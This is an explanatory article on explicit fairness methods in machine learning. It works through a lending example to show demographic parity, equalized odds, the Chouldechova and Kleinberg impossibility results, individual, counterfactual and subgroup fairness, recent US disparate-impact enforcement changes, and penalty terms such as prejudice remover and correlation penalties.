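# How explicit fairness methods in machine learning are classified: penalties and hard constraints, known and unknown sensitive attributes

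## How fairness enters model training, and the three questions used to sort methods

Research on fairness in machine learning studies models whose decisions affect groups of people unequally, and ways to correct them. Lenders use predictive models to decide whom to lend to, and US courts use them to score how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica found that one of these court tools wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of remedies. Explicit fairness methods are those that build a fairness requirement into the model's training objective. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by three questions: what kind of fairness the developer wants, whether the requirement is a penalty or a hard constraint, and whether the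 data record the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race.

Fairness methods build on ordinary classification. A lender, for example, might use a classifier to predict from an applicant's income and credit history whether the applicant would repay a loan. Most classifiers first compute a score, in this case roughly the probability of repayment, and give a positive answer when the score passes a threshold. To build a classifier, developers collect training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, and choose a loss, which measures how bad each kind of mistake is. Training then searches for the model settings with the lowest average loss over those cases.

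The choice of loss affects which loans are approved. If both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same, the best rule is to approve whenever repayment is more likely than not. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a credit example in which a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so lending is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment exceeds 6/7. Neither threshold depends on the applicant's group. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. For lenders in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age.

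### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Computer scientists have argued for well over a decade against simply leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, or through blindness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that other data can encode the same trait. For example, deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a man's Facebook profile does not hide his sexual orientation if the preferences of his male friends reveal it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejected unawareness for the same reason. The problem also occurs without computers. In redlining, the US practice of denying services to whole neighborhoods, the postal code looked neutral but stood in for race, as the course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* explains.

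A feature that stands in for a sensitive attribute in this way is called a proxy. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which is only weakly associated with being female. A browsing history contains many such weak clues, and together they can identify a person's gender far more accurately than any one of them. If a developer deletes the gender column from such data and retrains, the new model will use these clues instead and can end up computing essentially the same function as the old one.

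In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about a sensitive attribute remains in the data after the attribute is deleted. They trained classifiers to predict the attribute from all the other features and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year; 0.69 for race in the Compas data on US defendants; and 0.998 for gender in a set of chest images.

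A second experiment by Ceccon and colleagues shows how this affects decisions. Their models never received the sensitive attribute as an input. They changed positive training labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, then measured on uncorrupted test data how much more often the models recognized positive cases in the advantaged group. On Adult, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with clean labels and 0.55 after the researchers relabeled every high-earning woman in the training data as a low earner, so the models had learned to underestimate women's incomes without a column for sex. On Compas, where the proxies are weaker, the gap hardly changed, going from 0.17 to 0.15.

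Lenders often delete the proxies as well. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as a protected trait, and notes that lenders who remove such features lose predictive accuracy. Occupation, for example, is related to income as well as gender. Ignoring a protected trait is also not always fairer. *Classification* points out that some medication depends on race for legitimate reasons, and a rule that removes this dependence can harm the patient. A developer who wants fair decisions therefore has to measure the decisions themselves for each group.

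### Three measures on one example

Suppose ten women and ten men apply for loans, and six of the women and seven of the men are qualified, meaning they would repay. A model approves four women, three of them qualified, and seven men, six of them qualified. The figures are adapted from an example by Wan and colleagues about predicting income on the Adult data.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
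| Qualified | 6 | 7 |
| Approved | 4 | 7 |
| Approved and qualified | 3 | 6 |
| Approved and unqualified | 1 | 1 |
| Positive rate (approved, among all) | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| True positive rate (approved, among the qualified) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| False positive rate (approved, among the unqualified) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

The model makes six mistakes in twenty decisions. Four of them involve women. It turns down three women who would have repaid and approves one who would not have. A loss that counts mistakes equals six no matter whom they involve, so training on that loss alone does nothing to prevent mistakes from falling more heavily on one group.

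Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and A for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).

The model fails it, with a parity gap of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Equal opportunity requires the same equality among qualified applicants only:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man).

Here the gap is about 0.36. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates (the same equation with Y = 0), and these differ by only 0.08 between the groups. The true positive rates can be equal only at zero or one, because one is a number of sixths and the other a number of sevenths. In practice, developers accept a small gap.

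Hardt and colleagues proposed the second and third measures because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed, since it does not ensure fairness and can rule out a perfect model. The twenty applicants illustrate both problems. If the lender also approved the three unqualified women it had turned down, the women's positive rate would rise to 0.70 and the parity gap would fall to zero, but no additional qualified women would get loans, and the women's false positive rate would rise to 4/4. A model that makes no mistakes would approve 6 women and 7 men, which violates demographic parity by 0.10 but satisfies equalized odds exactly.

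A lender generally cannot satisfy equalized odds and also approve women and men at the same rate. Suppose 60% of women and 70% of men are qualified, and both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, as equalized odds requires. The model then approves 0.6t + 0.4f of women and 0.7t + 0.3f of men. The difference is 0.1(t − f), which is zero only if t = f, meaning that the model approves unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones. *Classification* proves the general result for any yes-or-no outcome where the groups differ in their share of qualified members and the predictions are of any use.

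Demographic parity still has one advantage, which is that it does not use Y. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both depend on Y, and in real data Y is whatever somebody recorded. If high-earning women are recorded as low earners, as in the corrupted Adult labels, they drop out of the "qualified" group, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity whatever it predicts for them. Ceccon and colleagues therefore regard demographic parity as most relevant where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain.

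### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

A developer who has chosen a fairness measure can act at any of three points. The first is the data (pre-processing). Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but can also reveal an applicant's age. A lender could trim the values so that the feature no longer identifies an age group but still helps somewhat to predict repayment. If the altered features together hold no information about the sensitive attribute, any model trained on them satisfies demographic parity. This guarantee is strong, but the condition is hard to meet for the same reasons that unawareness fails.

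Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its outputs. The lender in the example might approve each of the six rejected women with probability one half. Expected approvals rise from 4 to 7, which closes the parity gap. But random approval does not distinguish good applicants from bad, so the women's expected true positive rate rises to 4.5/6 = 0.75 while their expected false positive rate rises to 2.5/4, about 0.63. Hardt and colleagues developed a method for equalized odds. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, any such adjustment is defined by four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction, and a linear program finds the four that satisfy equalized odds with the lowest expected loss. Post-processing needs no retraining and works even when the developer can't see inside the model. The common objection is that it openly applies different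 standards to different groups. It also requires knowing the applicant's group when the decision is made.

In-processing methods intervene during training, between preparing the data and adjusting the model's outputs. Because training then optimizes for accuracy and fairness together, these methods can preserve the most accuracy. However, the developer needs the raw data and the training code, and a method designed for one class of model may not carry over to another. Wan and colleagues add that training can exaggerate biases present in the data, so cleaner data alone may not suffice. Most of the research has also focused on this stage. A much larger survey, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), covers 341 publications, of which 212 intervene in training, 123 in the data and 56 in the outputs, with some counted under more than one heading. The boundaries between these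 categories are not sharp. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes, for instance, that resampling the training data could count as intervening in either the data or the training.

### Explicit and implicit mitigation

Wan and colleagues classify methods applied during training by where in the model the correction happens. Explicit mitigation puts fairness into the training objective. The developer either adds a fairness term to the loss, so that training balances unfairness against error, or minimizes the loss only among models whose unfairness stays within a stated limit. A limit of 0.10 on the parity gap would exclude the lending model above, whereas under a penalty that model could still have the lowest total loss if every fairer alternative made enough additional mistakes.

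Implicit mitigation changes the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a deep network computes from an applicant's data before making a decision. If those numbers contain no information about gender, decisions based on them should not depend on gender either. Adversarial training is the best-known method. In the version that Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey published in 2015, one network (the encoder) turns the applicant's data into the representation, and a second predicts the outcome from it. A third, the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute from the same representation. A fourth reconstructs the original data, which keeps the representation from losing its information about the applicant. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to predict the attribute more accurately and, with the adversary held fixed, adjusting the other networks to predict the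 outcome well while making the adversary less accurate. The aim is a representation from which the adversary can predict the attribute no better than chance.

A later version, by Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, gives the adversary the model's prediction instead of the internal numbers. The adversary's inputs determine which fairness measure the model is pushed toward. The measure is demographic parity if the adversary receives only the prediction, equalized odds if it also receives the true outcome, and equal opportunity if only the qualified cases are used. This comes close to an explicit method, although the survey classifies it as implicit. Wan and colleagues cite an application to predicting repeat offenses, in which adversarial training cut the gap between racial groups from 0.05 to 0.01 in false positive rates and from 0.27 to 0.02 in false negative rates, with no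 clear drop in accuracy. They also caution that a representation free of the attribute does not guarantee fair decisions. Whether decisions are fair depends on the task and on the measure applied afterwards.

### The 2021 table

Wan and colleagues summarize their classification of explicit methods in a table with a column for each of the three questions. The fairness goal can be disparate impact, disparate treatment or a hybrid. The survey uses "disparate impact" to mean unfairness between groups and "disparate treatment" to mean unequal handling of similar individuals. Both terms come from US law, where they have different meanings. In lending, according to Sharma, disparate treatment generally means using demographic information or proxies for it to make decisions. The training scheme is either regularization (the penalty) or constrained optimization (the limit). The sensitive attribute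 is known, unknown or "beyond", which covers fairness problems that involve no such attribute. The seven combinations that contain methods follow, each with one example.

| Fairness goal | Training scheme | Sensitive attribute | One method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Regularization | Known | Prejudice index |
| Disparate impact | Constrained optimization | Known | Covariance constraints |
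| Disparate impact | Constrained optimization | Unknown | Distributionally robust optimization |
| Disparate impact | Constrained optimization | Beyond | Matching papers to reviewers |
| Disparate treatment | Regularization | Known | Controlled direct effect |
| Disparate treatment | Constrained optimization | Known | The similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues |
| Hybrid | Constrained optimization | Known | Subgroup fairness |

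The columns correspond to decisions a developer faces. Without a goal, the developer has nothing to write into the objective. The scheme determines whether the model may accept some unfairness in exchange for accuracy. The attribute matters because a lender with no record of who is a woman cannot compute the 0.40 and the 0.70, and cannot use most of the methods in the table. The row assigned to some methods is doubtful.

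The table is also a selection. Wan and colleagues searched iteratively for representative work and did not claim their list was complete. It has about twenty explicit methods, while the larger survey has 212 training-stage publications. They revised the text in 2022, and a journal published it as *In-Processing Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023). Three goals, two schemes and three states of the attribute allow eighteen combinations. Eleven are blank, including every combination of a penalty with an unknown attribute. A blank shows only that Wan and colleagues listed no representative paper there. It is weak evidence that nobody had tried the combination, and it does not show that the combination cannot work.

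## Fairness goals for groups, individuals and subgroups

The "disparate impact" rows of the table cover every measure that compares one group with another. Wan and colleagues list eight such measures, and researchers use others. The lending model also does worse for women on these three:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct decisions, among all) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| True positive rate minus false positive rate | 0.25 | 0.52 |
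| Positive predictive value (qualified, among the approved) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

A model that made no mistakes would close all three gaps, but the parity gap of 0.10 would remain because more of the men are qualified. The lender could close it only by deliberately approving an unqualified woman or rejecting a qualified man.

### Why group measures conflict

Fairness measures that a perfect model satisfies together start to conflict when the model makes mistakes, as real models do. The best-known case is the court tool Compas. ProPublica compared its error rates for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind Compas, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, found that both sides had their facts right,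 and proved that this was not a coincidence.

Her proof uses one equation. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the women in the lending example, p is 0.6, so the equation gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.25. For the men, p is 0.7. If the lender adjusts the model so that men have the same PPV and TPR as women, the men's false positive rate becomes 7/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.39. Unqualified men would then get loans more often than unqualified women. The lender could prevent this only by giving up equal PPV or equal TPR, or by using a model that never approves an unqualified applicant, which would make both false positive rates zero. In the Compas data, 51% of Black defendants and 39%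 of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

Chouldechova then worked out how unequal error rates would affect defendants under a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the gap were 0.20 and the penalties two years apart, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve almost five months more on average than white defendants who did not.

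*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. It shows that three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first, calibration within groups, means that among women with a score of 0.8, 80% repay, and likewise for men and for every other score. The second, balance for the positive class, means that qualified women and qualified men have the same average score. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for unqualified women and men.

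The lending example shows why. Calibration makes the average score 0.6 for all women and 0.7 for all men. Let q be the average score of qualified applicants and u that of unqualified ones, which the balance conditions make the same for both sexes. Then

0.6q + 0.4u = 0.6 and 0.7q + 0.3u = 0.7.

The only solution is q = 1 and u = 0, so the model must be certain about every applicant and always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their results hold however the scores are produced, including by a human judge.

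A developer therefore has to choose which measure to give up. The theorems do not settle this choice, which depends on the use. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and leaves it out of her analysis. In the 2021 table, two methods in the "disparate impact" row can pursue incompatible goals. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, gave unequal misclassification rates a separate name, disparate mistreatment, but Wan and colleagues put the 2016 method under disparate impact. Comparing methods from that row therefore requires checking which measure each one was built to satisfy.

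### Treating similar people similarly

Group measures are averages, so they also allow unfairness within a group. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving the women least likely to repay, perhaps to make lending to women look risky. To rule this out, Dwork and colleagues proposed that any two people who are similar for the task should be treated similarly.

Their classifier, M, gives each applicant x a probability of each outcome. A distance d(x, y) states how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, and a second distance, D, states how different their outcome probabilities are. Fairness requires, for every pair of applicants,

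D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition. When the outcomes are approval and rejection, D can be the difference between two approval probabilities. If a woman and a man are at distance 0.1 and the man has an 80% chance of approval, the woman must have at least a 70% chance. A model that always approves him and always rejects her breaks the condition, because the difference is 1. This is why Dwork and colleagues allow random decisions.

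The twenty applicants form 190 pairs, so the lender must meet 190 such conditions. It can find the approval probabilities that meet them all with the lowest expected loss by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance of approval satisfies every condition.

Individual fairness sometimes ensures approximate demographic parity. If the lender can pair each woman with a man so that the average distance within pairs is 0.1, the approval rates of the two groups can differ by at most 0.1. When the groups are far apart, individual fairness allows a large parity gap. A lender who also wants parity must add it as a separate requirement and accept some unequal treatment of similar people.

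This approach depends on who sets the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two job applicants who each have a year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. The employer has to put a number on the difference between them, and between each of them and every other applicant. The paper concludes that the approach does not suit fields without a trustworthy measure.

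The measure can also reflect a judgment about past disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues mention that some US colleges add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups, and their framework allows a distance that does the same. Wan and colleagues describe the rule more narrowly, as equal outcomes for people with similar non-sensitive attributes. Their version requires two students with the same SAT score to be treated alike, whereas the original can require the opposite decision if the distance counts one of them as the stronger candidate.

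Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, proposed reducing the work of measuring how different people are by having a panel of experts score only a small sample of pairs. The sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, but it can support a weaker guarantee that people in each of a very large number of subgroups are treated differently only in proportion to how different they are on average. Somebody still has to choose the experts, and their scores involve the same contestable judgments.

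### Comparing a person with a hypothetical self

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, took another approach to individuals. They compare each applicant with the same applicant in a world where the sensitive attribute had been different. With A for the attribute, X for the other recorded features and U for unrecorded background factors, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

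P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The notation A←a′ means that the analyst sets A to a′ and recomputes everything it influences. For a female applicant, the analyst first infers her background factors U from her recorded data. The analyst then changes her sex in the model, recomputes features such as income that may depend on sex, and checks whether the prediction changes.

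The car insurance example in "Counterfactual Fairness" shows how counterfactual fairness differs from ignoring the sensitive attribute. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by car color alone will overcharge that group. If the insurer uses both race and color in a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the color preference that comes from race, and what remains reflects aggressiveness. In this case the prices are counterfactually fair only if the model includes race.

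A model that makes no mistakes can also fail counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of a group, who then default on loans more often. Group membership is then a cause of default, so even a perfect prediction of default would change if the person's group changed. A lending model without mistakes could therefore be counterfactually unfair if discrimination had lowered the women's ability to repay.

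Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair depends on a causal model, which the developer has to supply. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions generally cannot be tested, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. The option that requires the fewest assumptions is to use only features that the sensitive attribute does not influence, but for attributes such as race and sex there are often few or no such features.

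Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex had influenced both the entrance test scores and the earlier grades, so they assumed a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and predicted from an estimate of it. The typical prediction error (root-mean-square error) was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. A second fair model, which made stronger assumptions, had an error of 0.918.

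Accuracy fell only modestly, but the evidence for fairness is circular. Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary models on hypothetical students generated from their own assumed causal model. The ordinary models were unfair with respect to race. They were not unfair with respect to sex, because the fitted causal model had only a weak link from sex to test scores and grades. Analysts who drew the causal links differently could reach a different verdict on the same predictions, and it might be impossible to tell from the data who was right. Kusner and colleagues point to later work that requires approximate fairness under several rival causal models at once. This helps when experts disagree about a few specific links, but not when all the candidate models contain the same mistake.

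### Subgroups that single-attribute checks miss

The "hybrid" rows of the table include methods that check combinations of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) motivated these with an example. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else.

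| Share approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A check by sex finds 50% for men and for women. A check by race finds 50% for Black and for white applicants. Demographic parity holds perfectly for each attribute, but no Black woman and no white man can get a loan. (Wan and colleagues retell this example with the wronged subgroups mixed up: they name the two that the classifier favors.)

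The obvious remedy is to check every subgroup, but this cannot work without some restriction. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, if that counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to subgroups that a simple rule over the sensitive attributes can define, such as a combination of race, sex and age band. They also weight each gap by the subgroup's size. For demographic parity, the requirement on every subgroup g is

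(share of the population in g) × |approval rate overall − approval rate in g| ≤ γ,

where γ is a limit that the developer sets. In the example, Black women score 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, while women as a whole and Black people as a whole both score zero.

The weighting keeps chance results in tiny subgroups from dominating the measure, but it also weakens the protection those subgroups get. With γ at 0.01, a lender could reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population. Differential fairness, which Wan and colleagues also list as hybrid, has no such weighting. It limits the ratio between the approval rates for any two combinations of attributes, so a small subgroup gets the same protection as a large one, at least when the data include enough of its members to estimate a rate.

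Checking subgroups one at a time soon becomes impractical, since eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no method is fast in every case. Because of this link, developers can search for mistreated subgroups with the same tools they routinely use to train good classifiers on problems that are hard in theory.

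The training method is a game between two procedures, a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties for unfairness to the subgroups found so far. The auditor then searches for the subgroup that an equal mixture of the classifiers chosen so far treats most unfairly, and adds it to the list. The final model is such a mixture, so each decision comes from a classifier drawn at random. In the gerrymandering example, the auditor might find Black women in an early round, and the learner would then be penalized for rejecting them all. One version of the game by Kearns and colleagues provably gets close to the best fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds. The simpler version they used in practice provably gets there only as the number of rounds grows without limit. Both proofs assume that each procedure solves its own search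 problem perfectly, which real software does not do.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) compared the simpler version of the game with training that constrained only single attributes, using false positive rates as the measure. On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute constraints left much more subgroup unfairness than the game. On the fourth, about law students passing the bar exam, the single-attribute constraints did almost as well. This kind of gerrymandering therefore arises unintentionally in ordinary training, though not in every dataset.

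The loss of accuracy varied between datasets. On data about violent crime in US communities, the game reduced the largest size-weighted gap from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the population, that is a reduction from 26 percentage points to less than 5. On data about students' course performance, the game removed all the subgroup unfairness its auditor could detect, and the error rate rose by two percentage points.

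These results have several weaknesses. On Adult, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, although it still produced a range of usable trade-offs between error and fairness. The auditor can also miss a mistreated subgroup, which would make a model look fairer than it is. To test this, the researchers reduced the crime data to two sensitive attributes and exhaustively checked 400 subgroups. The largest gap fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 within about 1,300 rounds, so the auditor had not missed anything important there, but the full data has eighteen sensitive attributes. Most importantly, the researchers measured everything on the training data, so the study shows that training can meet the constraints but not how well the fairness carries over to new people.

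The 2018 experiments covered only the single-attribute constraints and models with no fairness constraint. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appears to credit this line of work with finding subgroup violations under reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing, but the experiments did not include any of these methods.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment in US law

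Wan and colleagues took the names of their two main goals from Zafar and colleagues, who had adapted them from US discrimination law. The survey uses these names to distinguish goals for groups from goals for individuals, whereas the law uses them to distinguish two kinds of violation. The legal tests for these violations involve more than a statistical measure.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, is the standard example of disparate impact law. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarizes the traditional test. First, the worker must show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. Second, the employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. If an employer used the lending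 model to screen job applicants, the parity gap of 0.30 would matter only at the first step, and with ten women and ten men it would not be statistically significant. None of the group measures in the survey includes the employer's justification.

In law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. This definition does not require a similarity score for every pair of people, and avoiding disparate treatment can conflict with the survey's goals. For example, a lender who approves rejected women at random until the approval rates match reduces "disparate impact" in the survey's sense, but commits disparate treatment by deciding on the basis of sex.

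The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such enforcement low priority. According to Knappenberger, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026 that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The office would presume that tests and background checks are job-related and would reserve liability for practices that suggest intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. On October 28 the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

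The same has happened in credit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its disparate-impact enforcement on August 7, 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The CFPB has rolled back its fair lending rule. It has also withdrawn a 2020 advisory on special credit programs for underserved communities (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*).

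These decisions change what federal agencies enforce, but they do not repeal any statute. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits, and courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. State laws also still apply. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against a protected group, even unintentionally.

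## Fairness as a weighted penalty in the loss

Once a developer has chosen a fairness measure, the simplest way to train for it is to add it to the loss as a penalty. Wan and colleagues give the general form, in which training looks for the model settings θ with the lowest value of

L(θ) + ρ‖θ‖² + ηR(θ).

L is the ordinary loss on the task. The middle term is a standard regularizer, also used outside fairness work, that penalizes large parameter values to keep the model from fitting noise in the training data. R is the fairness term, which grows as the model's outputs depend more on the sensitive attribute. η is a fixed weight that the developer chooses before training. The penalties in the 2021 table differ mainly in how they define R.

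### What a training step does

Training changes θ in many small steps. At each step, the program scores a batch of past cases, calculates how slight changes to each setting would affect the objective, and adjusts the settings slightly to lower it. This works only if the objective changes smoothly with θ, and the parity gap does not. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, a woman's score can rise from 0.42 to 0.49 without changing the gap, because she is still rejected. Most penalties therefore use a surrogate, a smooth quantity computed from scores instead of decisions.

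The simplest surrogate is the difference between the women's and the men's average scores. Suppose a batch contains the ten women and ten men of the lending example, and the women's average is lower. The loss pushes each score toward that applicant's own outcome, up for those who would repay and down for those who would not. Whether or not the applicants are qualified, the penalty pushes every woman's score up with strength η/10 and every man's down with the same strength. The loss and the penalty both push a qualified woman's score up, but they push an unqualified woman's score in opposite directions, and η helps determine which push is stronger.

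The weight η sets how much extra error training will accept for a given reduction in unfairness. The lending model's error rate and parity gap are both 0.30. Suppose the only alternative is to close the gap by approving the three remaining unqualified women, which raises the error rate to 0.45. If the loss is the error rate and R is the parity gap, the penalized loss is 0.30 + 0.30η for the original model and 0.45 for the alternative, so training selects the alternative only if η is above 0.5. At η = 0.4, the penalty leaves the gap unchanged at 0.30. The developer cannot tell from η alone how large the remaining gap will be, and for some sets of models no value of η produces the gap the developer wants.

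A suitable weight also depends on the units of the penalty R. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of fairness methods, used weights from 0.2 to 4 for the difference in average scores and from 50 to 1,000 for a kernel-based penalty. Developers normally train the model at several weights and compare the results.

### Mutual information and correlation

In 2012 Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, introduced a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the decision. With A for the group and Ŷ for the decision, it is

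I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) ln [P(a, ŷ) / (P(a)P(ŷ))],

summed over every combination of group and decision. It is zero only if the two are independent. In the lending example, 20% of all applicants are approved women, 30% rejected women, 35% approved men and 15% rejected men. If decisions did not depend on sex, these shares would be 27.5%, 22.5%, 27.5% and 22.5%. The mutual information is therefore

0.20 ln(0.20/0.275) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.225) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.275) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.225) ≈ 0.046 nats,

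where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The mutual information of 0.046 is small for a gap of 0.30, and it shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Halving the gap would leave about a quarter of the penalty, so the pressure to reduce the gap weakens as the groups converge. Holistic AI's documentation page *Prejudice Remover Regularizer* gives a normalized version, which divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two variables' entropies (their uncertainties). In the example, the normalized value is 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, applies the prejudice remover to logistic regression with a default η of 1. If the loss were the error rate, achieving complete independence in the lending example would lower the penalty by 0.046 at that weight, which is less than the 0.05 that one additional mistake in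 twenty decisions would add to the loss.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, used a simpler measure, the absolute value of the correlation between score and group:

R = |average of (s − s̄)(a − ā)| / (σₛσₐ),

where s is the score, a is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, bars mark averages and σ is the standard deviation. (The formula printed in their paper multiplies two separate sums, evidently a misprint.) With decisions in place of scores, the lending example gives 0.075/(0.50 × 0.497), or about 0.30.

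The same penalty can serve several fairness goals, depending on which cases are used to compute the correlation. Beutel and colleagues used it to push groups toward equal false positive rates rather than demographic parity. Their classifier detected items that broke a product's policy, and a false positive meant action against a user who had broken no rule, so they computed the correlation only over items that complied with the policy. A lender who wanted equal opportunity would compute it only over qualified applicants, which gives 0.39 in the example.

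Beutel and colleagues reported how often the system wrongly flagged one group's items relative to everyone else's. Replacing the original linear model with a small neural network cut this ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 without any fairness term. Adding the correlation penalty then cut it to 1.05. Adversarial training reached 1.04, but they found it unstable and preferred the penalty. When they added a penalty for a second group, the second group's ratio fell to 1.11, but its own false positive rate did not fall, so the rate for everyone else must have risen. They withheld the underlying rates as sensitive, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the change prevented.

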